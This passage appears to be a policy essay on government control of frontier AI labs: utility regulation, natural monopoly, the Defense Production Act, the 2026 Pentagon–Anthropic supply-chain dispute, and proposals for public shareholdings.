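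Other people want utility regulation because AI is dangerous. *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, opens with OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. That is a good reason to regulate AI, but an odd reason to choose utility regulation, which mainly protects customers from the company and doesn't require an electricity company to find out what its customers use the electricity for.

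### Is a frontier model a natural monopoly?

The usual economic reason for regulating a utility is that it is a natural monopoly. This means that one firm can supply total demand more cheaply than any group of firms could by sharing it. If C(q) is the cost of producing a quantity q, and total demand is Q, the condition is

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

for every way of splitting Q among two or more firms, so that q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ = Q. Economists call such a cost function subadditive.

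Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion, answering a query costs half a cent, and customers want one trillion queries. If every firm has to train its own model, the costs are as follows.

| Number of firms | Training | Answering queries | Total | Average cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion | 0.6 cents |
| 2 | $2 billion | $5 billion | $7 billion | 0.7 cents |
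| 4 | $4 billion | $5 billion | $9 billion | 0.9 cents |

Each query costs the same at every firm, so the total cost doesn't depend on how the firms divide the queries. Each extra firm adds $1 billion in training costs. On these assumptions the market is a natural monopoly, and it would still be one if training cost $1. The definition only covers whether a market is a natural monopoly, but a regulator needs to know how much the duplication costs. Here a second firm raises the total cost by a sixth. If training cost $100 billion, a second firm would nearly double the total cost.

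The law professor Tejas Narechania has argued that AI has the cost structure of a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, disagree, partly because training costs little compared with the size of the market. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and answering ChatGPT's users something like $5 billion, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. This shows that the market is large enough to support some duplication, but not that AI falls outside the definition of a natural monopoly.

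An industry is not a natural monopoly if a single firm's unit costs rise enough as it grows. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a ping-pong ball factory that reaches its capacity. Similarly, suppose an AI lab can answer 600 billion queries at half a cent each, but runs short of power and has to pay a full cent for each of the other 400 billion. Including fixed costs of $1 billion per firm, one firm spends $8 billion in total, while two firms answering 500 billion queries each spend $7 billion between them. Power and chips are scarce enough to make this plausible, but the second firm must have cheap capacity that the first could not have bought.

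The history of the market is also evidence against a monopoly. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. The company had the money and computers to dominate the field, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Goldstein and Salib count four companies, including Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI, that plausibly had the best model at some point within two or three years. They also calculate that the price of sending text to OpenAI's best model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million tokens in about eight months.

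Customers can also switch labs. A business that uses a model through an API can send the same request to a competitor's model, although it may have to rewrite its instructions and test everything again. Some scholars expected labs with popular models to gain a lead by collecting more user data. Goldstein and Salib reply that labs now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training reinforces what worked. If so, progress depends more on the quality of the practice tasks than on the number of users.

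Their best argument is that followers can match a leading model for much less money. They cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $125 million to match in two years. They point out that if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, a second railroad could soon have competed with the first.

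However, a customer who has to find software flaws before an attacker does can't substitute a two-year-old model for the newest one. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) saw a tendency towards natural monopoly specifically among the most capable models. GPT-4's clear lead at the time has since gone, but their distinction between the most capable models and the rest still matters for gating, because a government restricts a model when few others can do the same thing, which is also when customers have the fewest alternatives. Customers of one exceptional model might therefore benefit from some of the protections of utility regulation for a few months, even though the market as a whole doesn't need a utility regulator.

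Permanent regulation would be a poor way to provide them. Trucks were taking business from American railroads by the 1920s, and Congress responded in 1935 by regulating the trucks as well. It kept most of the controls on both until 1980. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* describes a similar problem in communications, where telephone, broadcasting and cable had separate rules until digital technology erased the differences between the services. Congress rewrote the law in 1996, and the federal regulator then carried it out through more than 100 rulemakings and other actions. Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now, even about modest market power, because the prospect of temporary profits encourages innovation.

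### The Vanderbilt proposal

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2024), Sitaraman and Pascal argue for utility-style regulation on security grounds. They reject the claim that the United States must leave its biggest companies alone to beat China. In their view, companies that face little competition will stop innovating and will overcharge the government, which may become too dependent on a supplier to refuse.

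Their plan has two parts. The government would build its own data centres, train its own models and employ its own experts, alongside private industry. It would also regulate private chip makers, cloud companies and model developers with three tools from utility law: non-discrimination rules, limits on foreign ownership, and structural separation. Structural separation keeps the owner of essential infrastructure out of the businesses that depend on it. Their example is the ban on railroads owning companies whose goods they carried, such as coal companies. A railroad with its own mine could refuse to carry a competitor's coal, or charge too much to carry it.

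Cloud companies have comparable interests in AI. According to Grogan, by early 2026 Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI and Amazon $8 billion into Anthropic, and each also sold computing power to the lab it had funded. Google runs a cloud business and trains its own frontier models.

Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and used to work in government supercomputing, published an irritated line-by-line reply a few weeks later, *A critique of the call for public AI*. Lockwood considers staffing the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "a more affordable mission-driven staff", but Lockwood answers that no such people exist in AI and that the government would have to match the labs' pay, sense of purpose and treatment of the best performers. This is a serious objection to a complete public alternative to the private labs, but it matters less for a small group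 of experts who test models and check contracts.

Lockwood also thinks the railroad comparison fails, because coal and railroads are each useful without the other, while a data centre is useless without chips, and chips are useless without models to run. This interdependence makes separation harder to design, but it also makes a lab that can't work without a cloud company more exposed to unfair treatment by that company. Lockwood argues more convincingly that an electricity company can't move its customers abroad, whereas AI developers face global competition and could move to a country with lighter rules.

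Events have favoured Sitaraman and Pascal on one point, their warning that a contractor might withhold an important product because of a political disagreement. Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever done so, and couldn't picture a successful one trying it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came close to an example. The company was defending limits on particular uses, not withdrawing from government work, but the dispute did show the government that a supplier could refuse it.

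The government can also get public computing without owning all the facilities and employing all the staff itself. Lockwood points to the national laboratories, where contractors run federal facilities and buy supercomputers from private manufacturers. The labs have gotten working machines this way for decades, though Sitaraman and Pascal regard that kind of dependence on contractors and suppliers as a weakness.

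### Serving everyone and refusing some

Sitaraman and Pascal's non-discrimination rule would require model developers to serve all customers neutrally. An approved-user list requires a developer to turn most customers away, so a government can't fully impose both on the same model at once. It could combine open access at home with export controls abroad, as Sitaraman and Pascal suggest, but the lists of June 2026 also excluded American customers.

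The conflict is also financial, because a utility covers its fixed costs by spreading them over many customers. In the earlier example, training adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each query if there are one trillion queries, but ten cents if a gate cuts demand to 10 billion. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes Dean Ball's complaint that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access". A lab can recover the money after a wider release, but Ball argues that every week of delay uses up part of the short period before competitors catch up and profits shrink.

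Still, common carriers do handle dangerous goods. American railroads must carry chlorine and other toxic chemicals on reasonable request from any shipper who follows the safety rules, which cover tank cars, routes and handling. The parallel is imperfect because the main worry with chlorine is an accident, while the worry with a cyber-capable model is the customer's intentions. Explosives are a closer parallel. Federal law restricts who may buy them, but the authorities must give a permit to any applicant who meets the listed conditions.

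A similar rule for AI might require proof of identity, a legitimate need for the model and consent to monitoring. A lab would then have to serve everyone who qualified, and a rejected applicant could appeal. This would give gated access some of the fairness of common carriage. There would be no such fairness if officials instead approved a list of names on unpublished grounds, because nobody could check whether they treated similar applicants alike.

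### The railroad takeover of 1917

For 26 months during and after the First World War, the American government ran the railroads and decided which freight should move first. By late 1917, war supplies had jammed the eastern ports and rail yards. The railroads' committee had failed to clear them, and federal agencies had marked so many shipments as urgent that the label had lost its meaning. President Woodrow Wilson announced a takeover on 26 December, using a 1916 law that let the president take control of transport in wartime.

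The government took possession of most of the country's main railroads and their equipment without buying them. Shareholders kept their shares, and many of the same managers went on running the trains under William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary and new director general of railroads. In March 1918 Congress promised each company a yearly payment based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government also had to return the property in good condition. Companies could accept these terms instead of suing for compensation under the Constitution.

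McAdoo pooled freight cars and terminals, sent goods by better routes regardless of who owned the track, and ordered standard locomotives. Congestion eased, but wages and other costs rose faster than revenue, even after he raised freight rates by about a quarter, and taxpayers lost more than $1 billion. McAdoo wanted five more years of federal control, and the rail unions wanted public ownership. Congress refused both and returned the railroads on 1 March 1920, with a six-month income guarantee and stronger peacetime regulation.

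Some of this would carry over to AI. The takeover separated control from ownership, and the 1918 law limited how long control could continue after the war. In an emergency, a government could similarly take charge of data centres and decide whose work runs first. The railroads are a less useful guide to running a lab, because much of a lab's value would leave with its researchers, while a railroad keeps its track and locomotives when people resign. Paying labs their average past income, as the railroads were paid, would not work either. The railroads had years of fairly steady income, but Goldstein and Salib noted in early 2026 that the frontier labs were losing a lot of money. Based on those losses, the formula would have given them a negative payment.

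Another difference is that there weren't enough trains in 1917, so officials had to put some shippers ahead of others. A government gate on AI models can exclude customers even when the lab has plenty of computers to serve them.

### Nuclear materials and nuclear secrets

Control of nuclear technology resembles gating more closely, because its purpose is to keep something dangerous from the wrong people. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a new Atomic Energy Commission owned all the fissile material produced in the United States and nearly all the plants that made it. The Act also created a legal category called Restricted Data for information about atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person was a private scientist with no government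 funding. It stayed secret unless the Commission released it.

In 1954, Congress let companies own reactors under licence and apply for permits to see some of the secret information. The government kept its monopoly on owning the fuel until 1964.

According to *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026), the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May 2026 that AI should be treated like nuclear technology because both have valuable civilian uses and catastrophic military ones. Khanna replies that a state can fence a reactor and inspect an enrichment plant, but cannot fence code and knowledge that have already spread to millions of laptops. That is right about published methods and open-weight models, but less true of a new frontier model whose weights sit on the computers of one company and its cloud provider. Khanna accepts that the comparison has some force there. Even so, an inspector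 can notice missing uranium, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original untouched.

Secrecy would also be harder to keep than in 1946. In 1979 the government got a court order stopping *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, even though the writer had relied largely on public sources. The government dropped the case about six months later, after another publication printed similar information. Labs in several countries already reach similar results within months of one another, so a born-secret rule for AI would often prevent American researchers from discussing results that foreigners could publish.

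OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, described a 2024 proposal to copy the Commission's approach, in which the government would own AI infrastructure and private companies would operate it. The site objected that unrestricted experimentation works better. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, one of Lockwood's examples, already runs in roughly this way. The arrangement could suit public research or classified work, but it would not control what private labs do on their own computers.

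Unlike an approved-user list, nuclear regulation restricts materials, plants and weapons knowledge but lets anyone buy electricity from a nuclear power station, because nobody can turn electricity into a bomb. A cyber-capable model can itself do harm, so controls on the lab are not enough. The parts of nuclear regulation that transfer best are background checks for staff, strict protection of the weights, and careful accounting for advanced chips, which, like uranium, are physical and come from a small number of suppliers. None of these helps a government decide which hospitals, banks or software companies should be allowed to use the finished model.

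## Legal powers over AI companies and their limits

The American government has no general power to tell an AI lab what to do, only narrower powers, most of which Congress designed with arms factories, foreign saboteurs or patent applicants in mind. Officials can do a lot with these powers, as Anthropic found in 2026, but none clearly lets the government take a lab's best model and keep it from everyone else.

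### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. Its most important powers for AI are priority orders, allocation and demands for information.

A priority order puts a government contract ahead of a company's other work. The president, or an agency acting for him, must consider the order necessary or appropriate for national defence, which the Act defines broadly. A company that can fill the order must accept it, though the government still pays. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 such orders a year, most of them routine.

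Allocation goes further, because officials decide who gets how much of a material, service or facility. In AI, the obvious resource to allocate is computing power. But the president can use the Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without seriously disrupting that market and causing hardship there.

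Officials can also demand reports and records they need to administer the Act. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 order to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it every few years, but the government was still using it in the autumn of 2026. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), Trump announced on 8 October that up to $150 million in funding under the Act would go to oil refineries. The spending powers and the priority powers have normally expired on the same date, so the priority powers are very probably in force too. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention.

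The Act does not allow the government to nationalise companies, although CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* describes how talk of using it during the Covid pandemic encouraged that impression. The original version let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

### Procurement and supply-chain risk

The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, as a buyer, may generally choose whom it deals with and on what terms. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A lab can decline a contract with such a clause. Before barring a company from all federal contracts, officials normally have to give it notice and a chance to respond.

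Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier more quickly if it poses a "supply chain risk".

| | Section 3252 (enacted in 2010) | Section 4713 (enacted in 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system | Any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation |
| Main conditions | A written finding that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would do; notice to Congress | Similar findings; notice to the company, which officials may postpone in urgent cases |
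| Where a company can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

Neither law lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from doing unrelated business with the excluded company. Before 2026, people mostly saw these laws as protection against foreign spies.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Military and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for these customers allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all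 lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical, as it thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would offer little protection. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

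The Pentagon answered that the military, acting within the law, should decide how to fight, and that no supplier should hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time when they needed an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that this was apparently the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The worry about exceptions is still reasonable, because a commander can't wait for a software company to respond.

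Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Rozenshtein (2026) argued the next day, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, that the Act's power to compel the company depended on what exactly the government demanded. Anthropic already sold Claude to the Pentagon, so an order for more of the same service would have been easy to defend. An order for the same model without the two contractual limits would have been less clear-cut. The Act's regulations let a supplier turn away a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, and the two sides would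 have disagreed about whether limits on use count as such terms. An order to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain requests would have been harder to defend, because a supplier can generally reject an order for something it does not make. The Act also excludes employment contracts, so the government could not have used it to order the researchers to stay and do the work.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some other agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo from Michael dated the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed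 Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on both supply-chain laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before deploying it. The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do this, and that only Anthropic's public criticism distinguished it from them. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair hearing, and that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under section 3252. Hegseth's lawyers conceded that no statute supported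 his order to contractors.

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion, and on 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny recounts that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on old models "trapped in amber". Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, since the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI policy. It considered any failure to give advance notice harmless because Anthropic could respond afterwards.

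Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that words such as "sabotage" limit the law to deceptive and subversive acts. She also thought that any replacement for Anthropic would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling treats openly stated licence terms as a security threat.

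The two courts disagree about whether the government was punishing speech, but they disagree less about supply-chain law than the results suggest, because they were reading different definitions. Lin has the better argument about the broadest measures, since a fear of tampering in military systems can't explain why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude. The majority has a stronger case about the Pentagon's own systems. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's observation that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted done. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that by ending its contracts, and nobody disputed its right to do so. The majority's definition is also so wide that it could cover almost any supplier that updates its software and enforces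 its licence.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. So at the start of December 2026, the section 4713 exclusion appears to still be in force, while Lin's ruling against the other measures stands unless a higher court reverses it.

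### Secrecy orders and new laws

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when someone applies for a patent. If a defence agency concludes that publishing the invention would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely, and about 6,000 orders have been in effect in recent years. The inventor can claim compensation.

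A lab can avoid an invention secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Labs keep many training methods as trade secrets, and they don't patent weights. Even a valid order might not stop a lab from selling access to a model, because customers who use it through an API don't learn how it works. Ordinary classification is also poorly suited to private research because it covers only information the government owns, produces or controls. Apart from export law, the most practical way to impose secrecy on a lab is therefore to give it a classified contract.

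Congress could fill many of these gaps. It can regulate interstate commerce, so it could require labs to get a licence before releasing a model, or reserve part of a lab's computing power for the government. It can also single out a company. In 2024 it ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish a named company without trial, but courts have generally accepted restrictions that protect security, such as a ban on the Russian firm Kaspersky's software in federal systems. A new law needs a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature, so presidents are tempted to act without one.

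### The steel mills and the limits on presidential power

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. He relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court found the seizure unlawful in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts.

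Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president's power to give such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized his action. If Congress has been silent, the outcome depends on the circumstances. A president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and he then wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't limit.

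Truman's order fell into the weakest category. Congress had considered letting presidents seize industries to settle strikes, and had decided against it in 1947. Two laws did allow seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. The seizure power in the Defense Production Act later lapsed. The one in the 1948 draft law still lets a president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. It applies to "articles or materials", and a court would have to decide whether an AI model is either.

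*Youngstown* offers little help to a company when the government merely refuses to buy something. Anthropic cited the case against Trump's order to the agencies, but lost on that point because it had not shown that he clearly exceeded his authority.

### Compensation and free speech

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about a pesticide maker's test data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets count as property. It added that a company has no claim if it handed over its data knowing that the government might use or disclose them. A lab that accepts similar conditions in exchange for a contract or licence might therefore give up its right to compensation.

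Two cases arising from the Second World War show how hard it is to say what else counts as a taking. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes, and in *Kimball Laundry* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the value of the customers the owner could no longer serve, as well as rent for the building. But when the government closed gold mines to free workers and equipment for more useful mining, the Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken the mines for itself.

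Free-speech claims about model outputs are less settled. A lab can argue that it makes editorial choices when it trains a model, and that users have a right to receive the answers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a case against the chatbot company Character.AI was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage. Courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but have let the government restrict its function more easily than its expressive content. A limit on finding software flaws would probably count as a restriction on function, making it easier for the government to defend. A lab would have a better case against an order to retrain its model to produce content the lab objects to, because the government would be compelling expression. Anthropic's successful claim in California was more traditional, because it concerned the company's own public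 statements.

### An order to supply the government and nobody else

If the president ordered a lab to supply its best model to the government and to nobody else, the government would have a fairly strong case for requiring the lab to supply it. The Defense Production Act probably lets officials put their own requests ahead of other customers' if the lab already sells the model.

Cutting off everyone else is much harder to justify. The Army and a bank can use the same model at once, whereas a tonne of steel taken by the Army is unavailable to anyone else. They do compete for computers, so the government could perhaps claim a large share of the lab's capacity, but that would not justify a total ban on other customers when capacity is left over. If the purpose is to keep a dangerous model away from the public, the president is using a law about shortages to deal with a different problem. Export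 law could exclude foreigners, but not American citizens using the model in the United States.

The lab's strongest challenge, which could stop the order altogether, is therefore that no statute authorises the ban. A court might go further and say that Congress had put the president in Jackson's weakest category of presidential power by restricting control of the civilian market. The main danger for the lab is that a court would defer to the government, as the D.C. Circuit majority did in Anthropic's case when it read a broadly worded statute in the government's favour.

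A claim for compensation also looks strong, especially if the government uses the model itself while forbidding other sales, as the Army did with the laundry. But courts rarely block a taking when the owner can sue for money afterwards. The lab would be compensated, perhaps years later, after a dispute over the value of a few months of exclusive sales at the frontier.

The lab might win a hearing by complaining about lack of notice, but it probably wouldn't get its customers back. The free-speech claim is the weakest of the four, unless the lab can show that officials were punishing it for its opinions or required it to change the model's output. If Congress passed a law authorising the same order, the lab would lose its best challenge and would mostly be arguing about how much the government should pay.

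### Pressure without an order

The government often doesn't need to test its legal powers, because it can ask labs to cooperate. A lab may comply because it agrees with the request, as OpenAI may have done when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, or because it fears the consequences of refusing.

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Some of this harm went beyond what the government claimed the power to impose. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work. Yet after the D.C. Circuit's decision, *What Anthropic Security Ruling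 Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

A lab also needs many approvals from officials. Anthropic's clearance for top-secret work took 18 months of vetting. Data centres need permits, and sales abroad may need licences. An official can delay any of these without giving a reason that a court could examine. As Lin pointed out, the Pentagon could have enforced even Hegseth's unlawful order by quietly declining to sign new contracts with companies that ignored it.

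A lab may win in court too late for it to matter, since a new model can lose its lead within months. Anthropic's case has lasted about nine months and may continue for years. Competitors may also take a lab's government work in the meantime. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic lost its place there.

The law puts some limits on this kind of pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But a lab would have to prove that officials made a threat and that speech was their target, and a request to delay a product may have nothing to do with speech. Anthropic had unusually good evidence because the president and the Secretary of War announced its punishment on social media and gave their reasons. If an official made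 the same threat over the phone, the lab would have much less evidence.

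## Government shareholdings and public ownership

A government that owns shares in a lab relies less on emergency laws, because company law and the terms of the shares give it rights as a shareholder. Those rights can be extensive or negligible, depending on the kind of share.

### What a share gives the state

An ordinary share gives its owner a vote and a claim on the company's profits. The company may pay out profits as dividends, and if it reinvests them instead, the shares should rise in value. Shareholders vote mainly to elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves major plans. Shareholders hardly ever vote on products, so a government with a large voting stake would have to work through the directors to influence who may use a model. American company law generally requires directors to act for the company and all its shareholders.

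A golden share gives its holder a veto over only certain listed decisions and usually pays no dividends. Suppose a lab has 1 billion shares worth $500 each and pays $10 billion a year in dividends. If the government held 100 million non-voting shares, its stake would be worth $50 billion and earn $1 billion a year, but it could not use those shares to block a new model. A single golden share with a veto over new models would let it do so, but would usually earn it no dividends.

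| | 10 per cent passive stake | One veto share |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $50 billion | None, as the government can't sell it |
| Yearly dividends | $1 billion | Nothing |
| The lab plans a release that the government opposes | The release goes ahead | The government can stop it |

Even if the 10 per cent stake carried votes, the other shareholders could easily outvote the government. The veto lets the government stop a release but not order one. The dividends in the example are also optimistic, because frontier labs have mostly been losing money. A state would profit mainly by selling its shares later at a higher price.

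Real companies mix these rights. The German state of Lower Saxony owns about 12 per cent of Volkswagen's capital but has 20 per cent of the votes, and it can block major decisions because they need a majority of more than 80 per cent. In 2023 Anthropic created a private version of a control share by giving a trust special shares with the power to elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

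### Federal stakes in other industries

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of federal funding for Intel into a stake of about 10 per cent. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most questions. By July 2026 the shares were worth five times what the government had paid, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026).

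Two months before the Intel deal, the government let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel in exchange for a golden share. U.S. Steel now needs the president's consent to move its headquarters or to close certain plants. In September 2025 the administration reportedly used this power to keep a plant in Illinois processing steel. The investment bank Jefferies describes the golden share as an exception in a portfolio that consists mostly of passive minority stakes. The golden share pays nothing, but it gives the government more influence over U.S. Steel than its $8.9 billion investment gives it over Intel.

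The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* listed a total of $26.7 billion across thirty deals in the summer of 2026. Harder (2026) reported in Axios, in *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook*, that by November the same tracker listed more than $30 billion across nearly 50 deals, including some arrangements short of ownership. Fortune (2026) found that some stakes were signed agreements, while others, including nine in quantum computing, were closer to term sheets, or outlines of deals still to be completed.

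### Proposals for AI companies

On 5 June 2026 President Trump said he would meet AI companies to discuss stakes that the government could pass on to the public. He called the idea "almost a partnership with the American public". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, found the details unclear. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that no legal mechanism existed.

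In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested that each leading AI company give the government 5 per cent of its shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) argues instead that Trump was demanding a cut in exchange for leaving the companies alone.

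A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June sets out a far more detailed plan. It would make the largest AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their shares to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, as a one-time tax. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would cover companies with at least $200 million in yearly receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. It would fall due 90 days after the bill became law, and younger companies would pay when they reached that size.

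A company like Google would also have 90 days to separate its AI business from everything else, which is very little time when its search engine, cloud service and AI models use the same computers. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* adds that the separated businesses could not share directors.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and no party could have more than four. The commission would have half the votes, so if all the other shareholders opposed it, it could block a proposal but not pass one. In practice many shareholders don't vote, so it would usually win.

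Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a yearly payout of 5 per cent could give every American more than $1,000. That comes to $350 billion a year. Most AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the commission would have to either make them pay out much more or sell some of its shares. Selling shares could weaken the lasting control that the bill also promises. If the commission sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, it would own only about 30 per cent of each company after ten years.

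None of these plans had become law by the start of December 2026. On 1 November, Trump was still only considering AI stakes. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, Kyrylenko (2026) objected that day that such stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington. No agreement with a frontier lab appears to have followed. Roll Call (2026) thought Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

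The next Congress will have Democratic majorities, but the party is divided over government shareholdings. Harder quotes Jennifer Granholm, President Biden's energy secretary, who would accept "a little bit of an ownership slice" for national security or competitiveness. Representative Sean Casten, a Democrat from Illinois, calls buying stakes in public companies "so, so, so dangerous" and can't see how a future president could sell the Intel shares without crashing their price. Trump could also veto a bill, although the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes him saying that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on some economic questions.

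### The case for ownership as a public benefit

Most advocates of public ownership care less about military power than about who gets AI's profits and who makes the decisions. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so its wealth should benefit humanity. According to Leddy, Cato analyst Tad DeHaven replied that the funds in Norway and Alaska hold income from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

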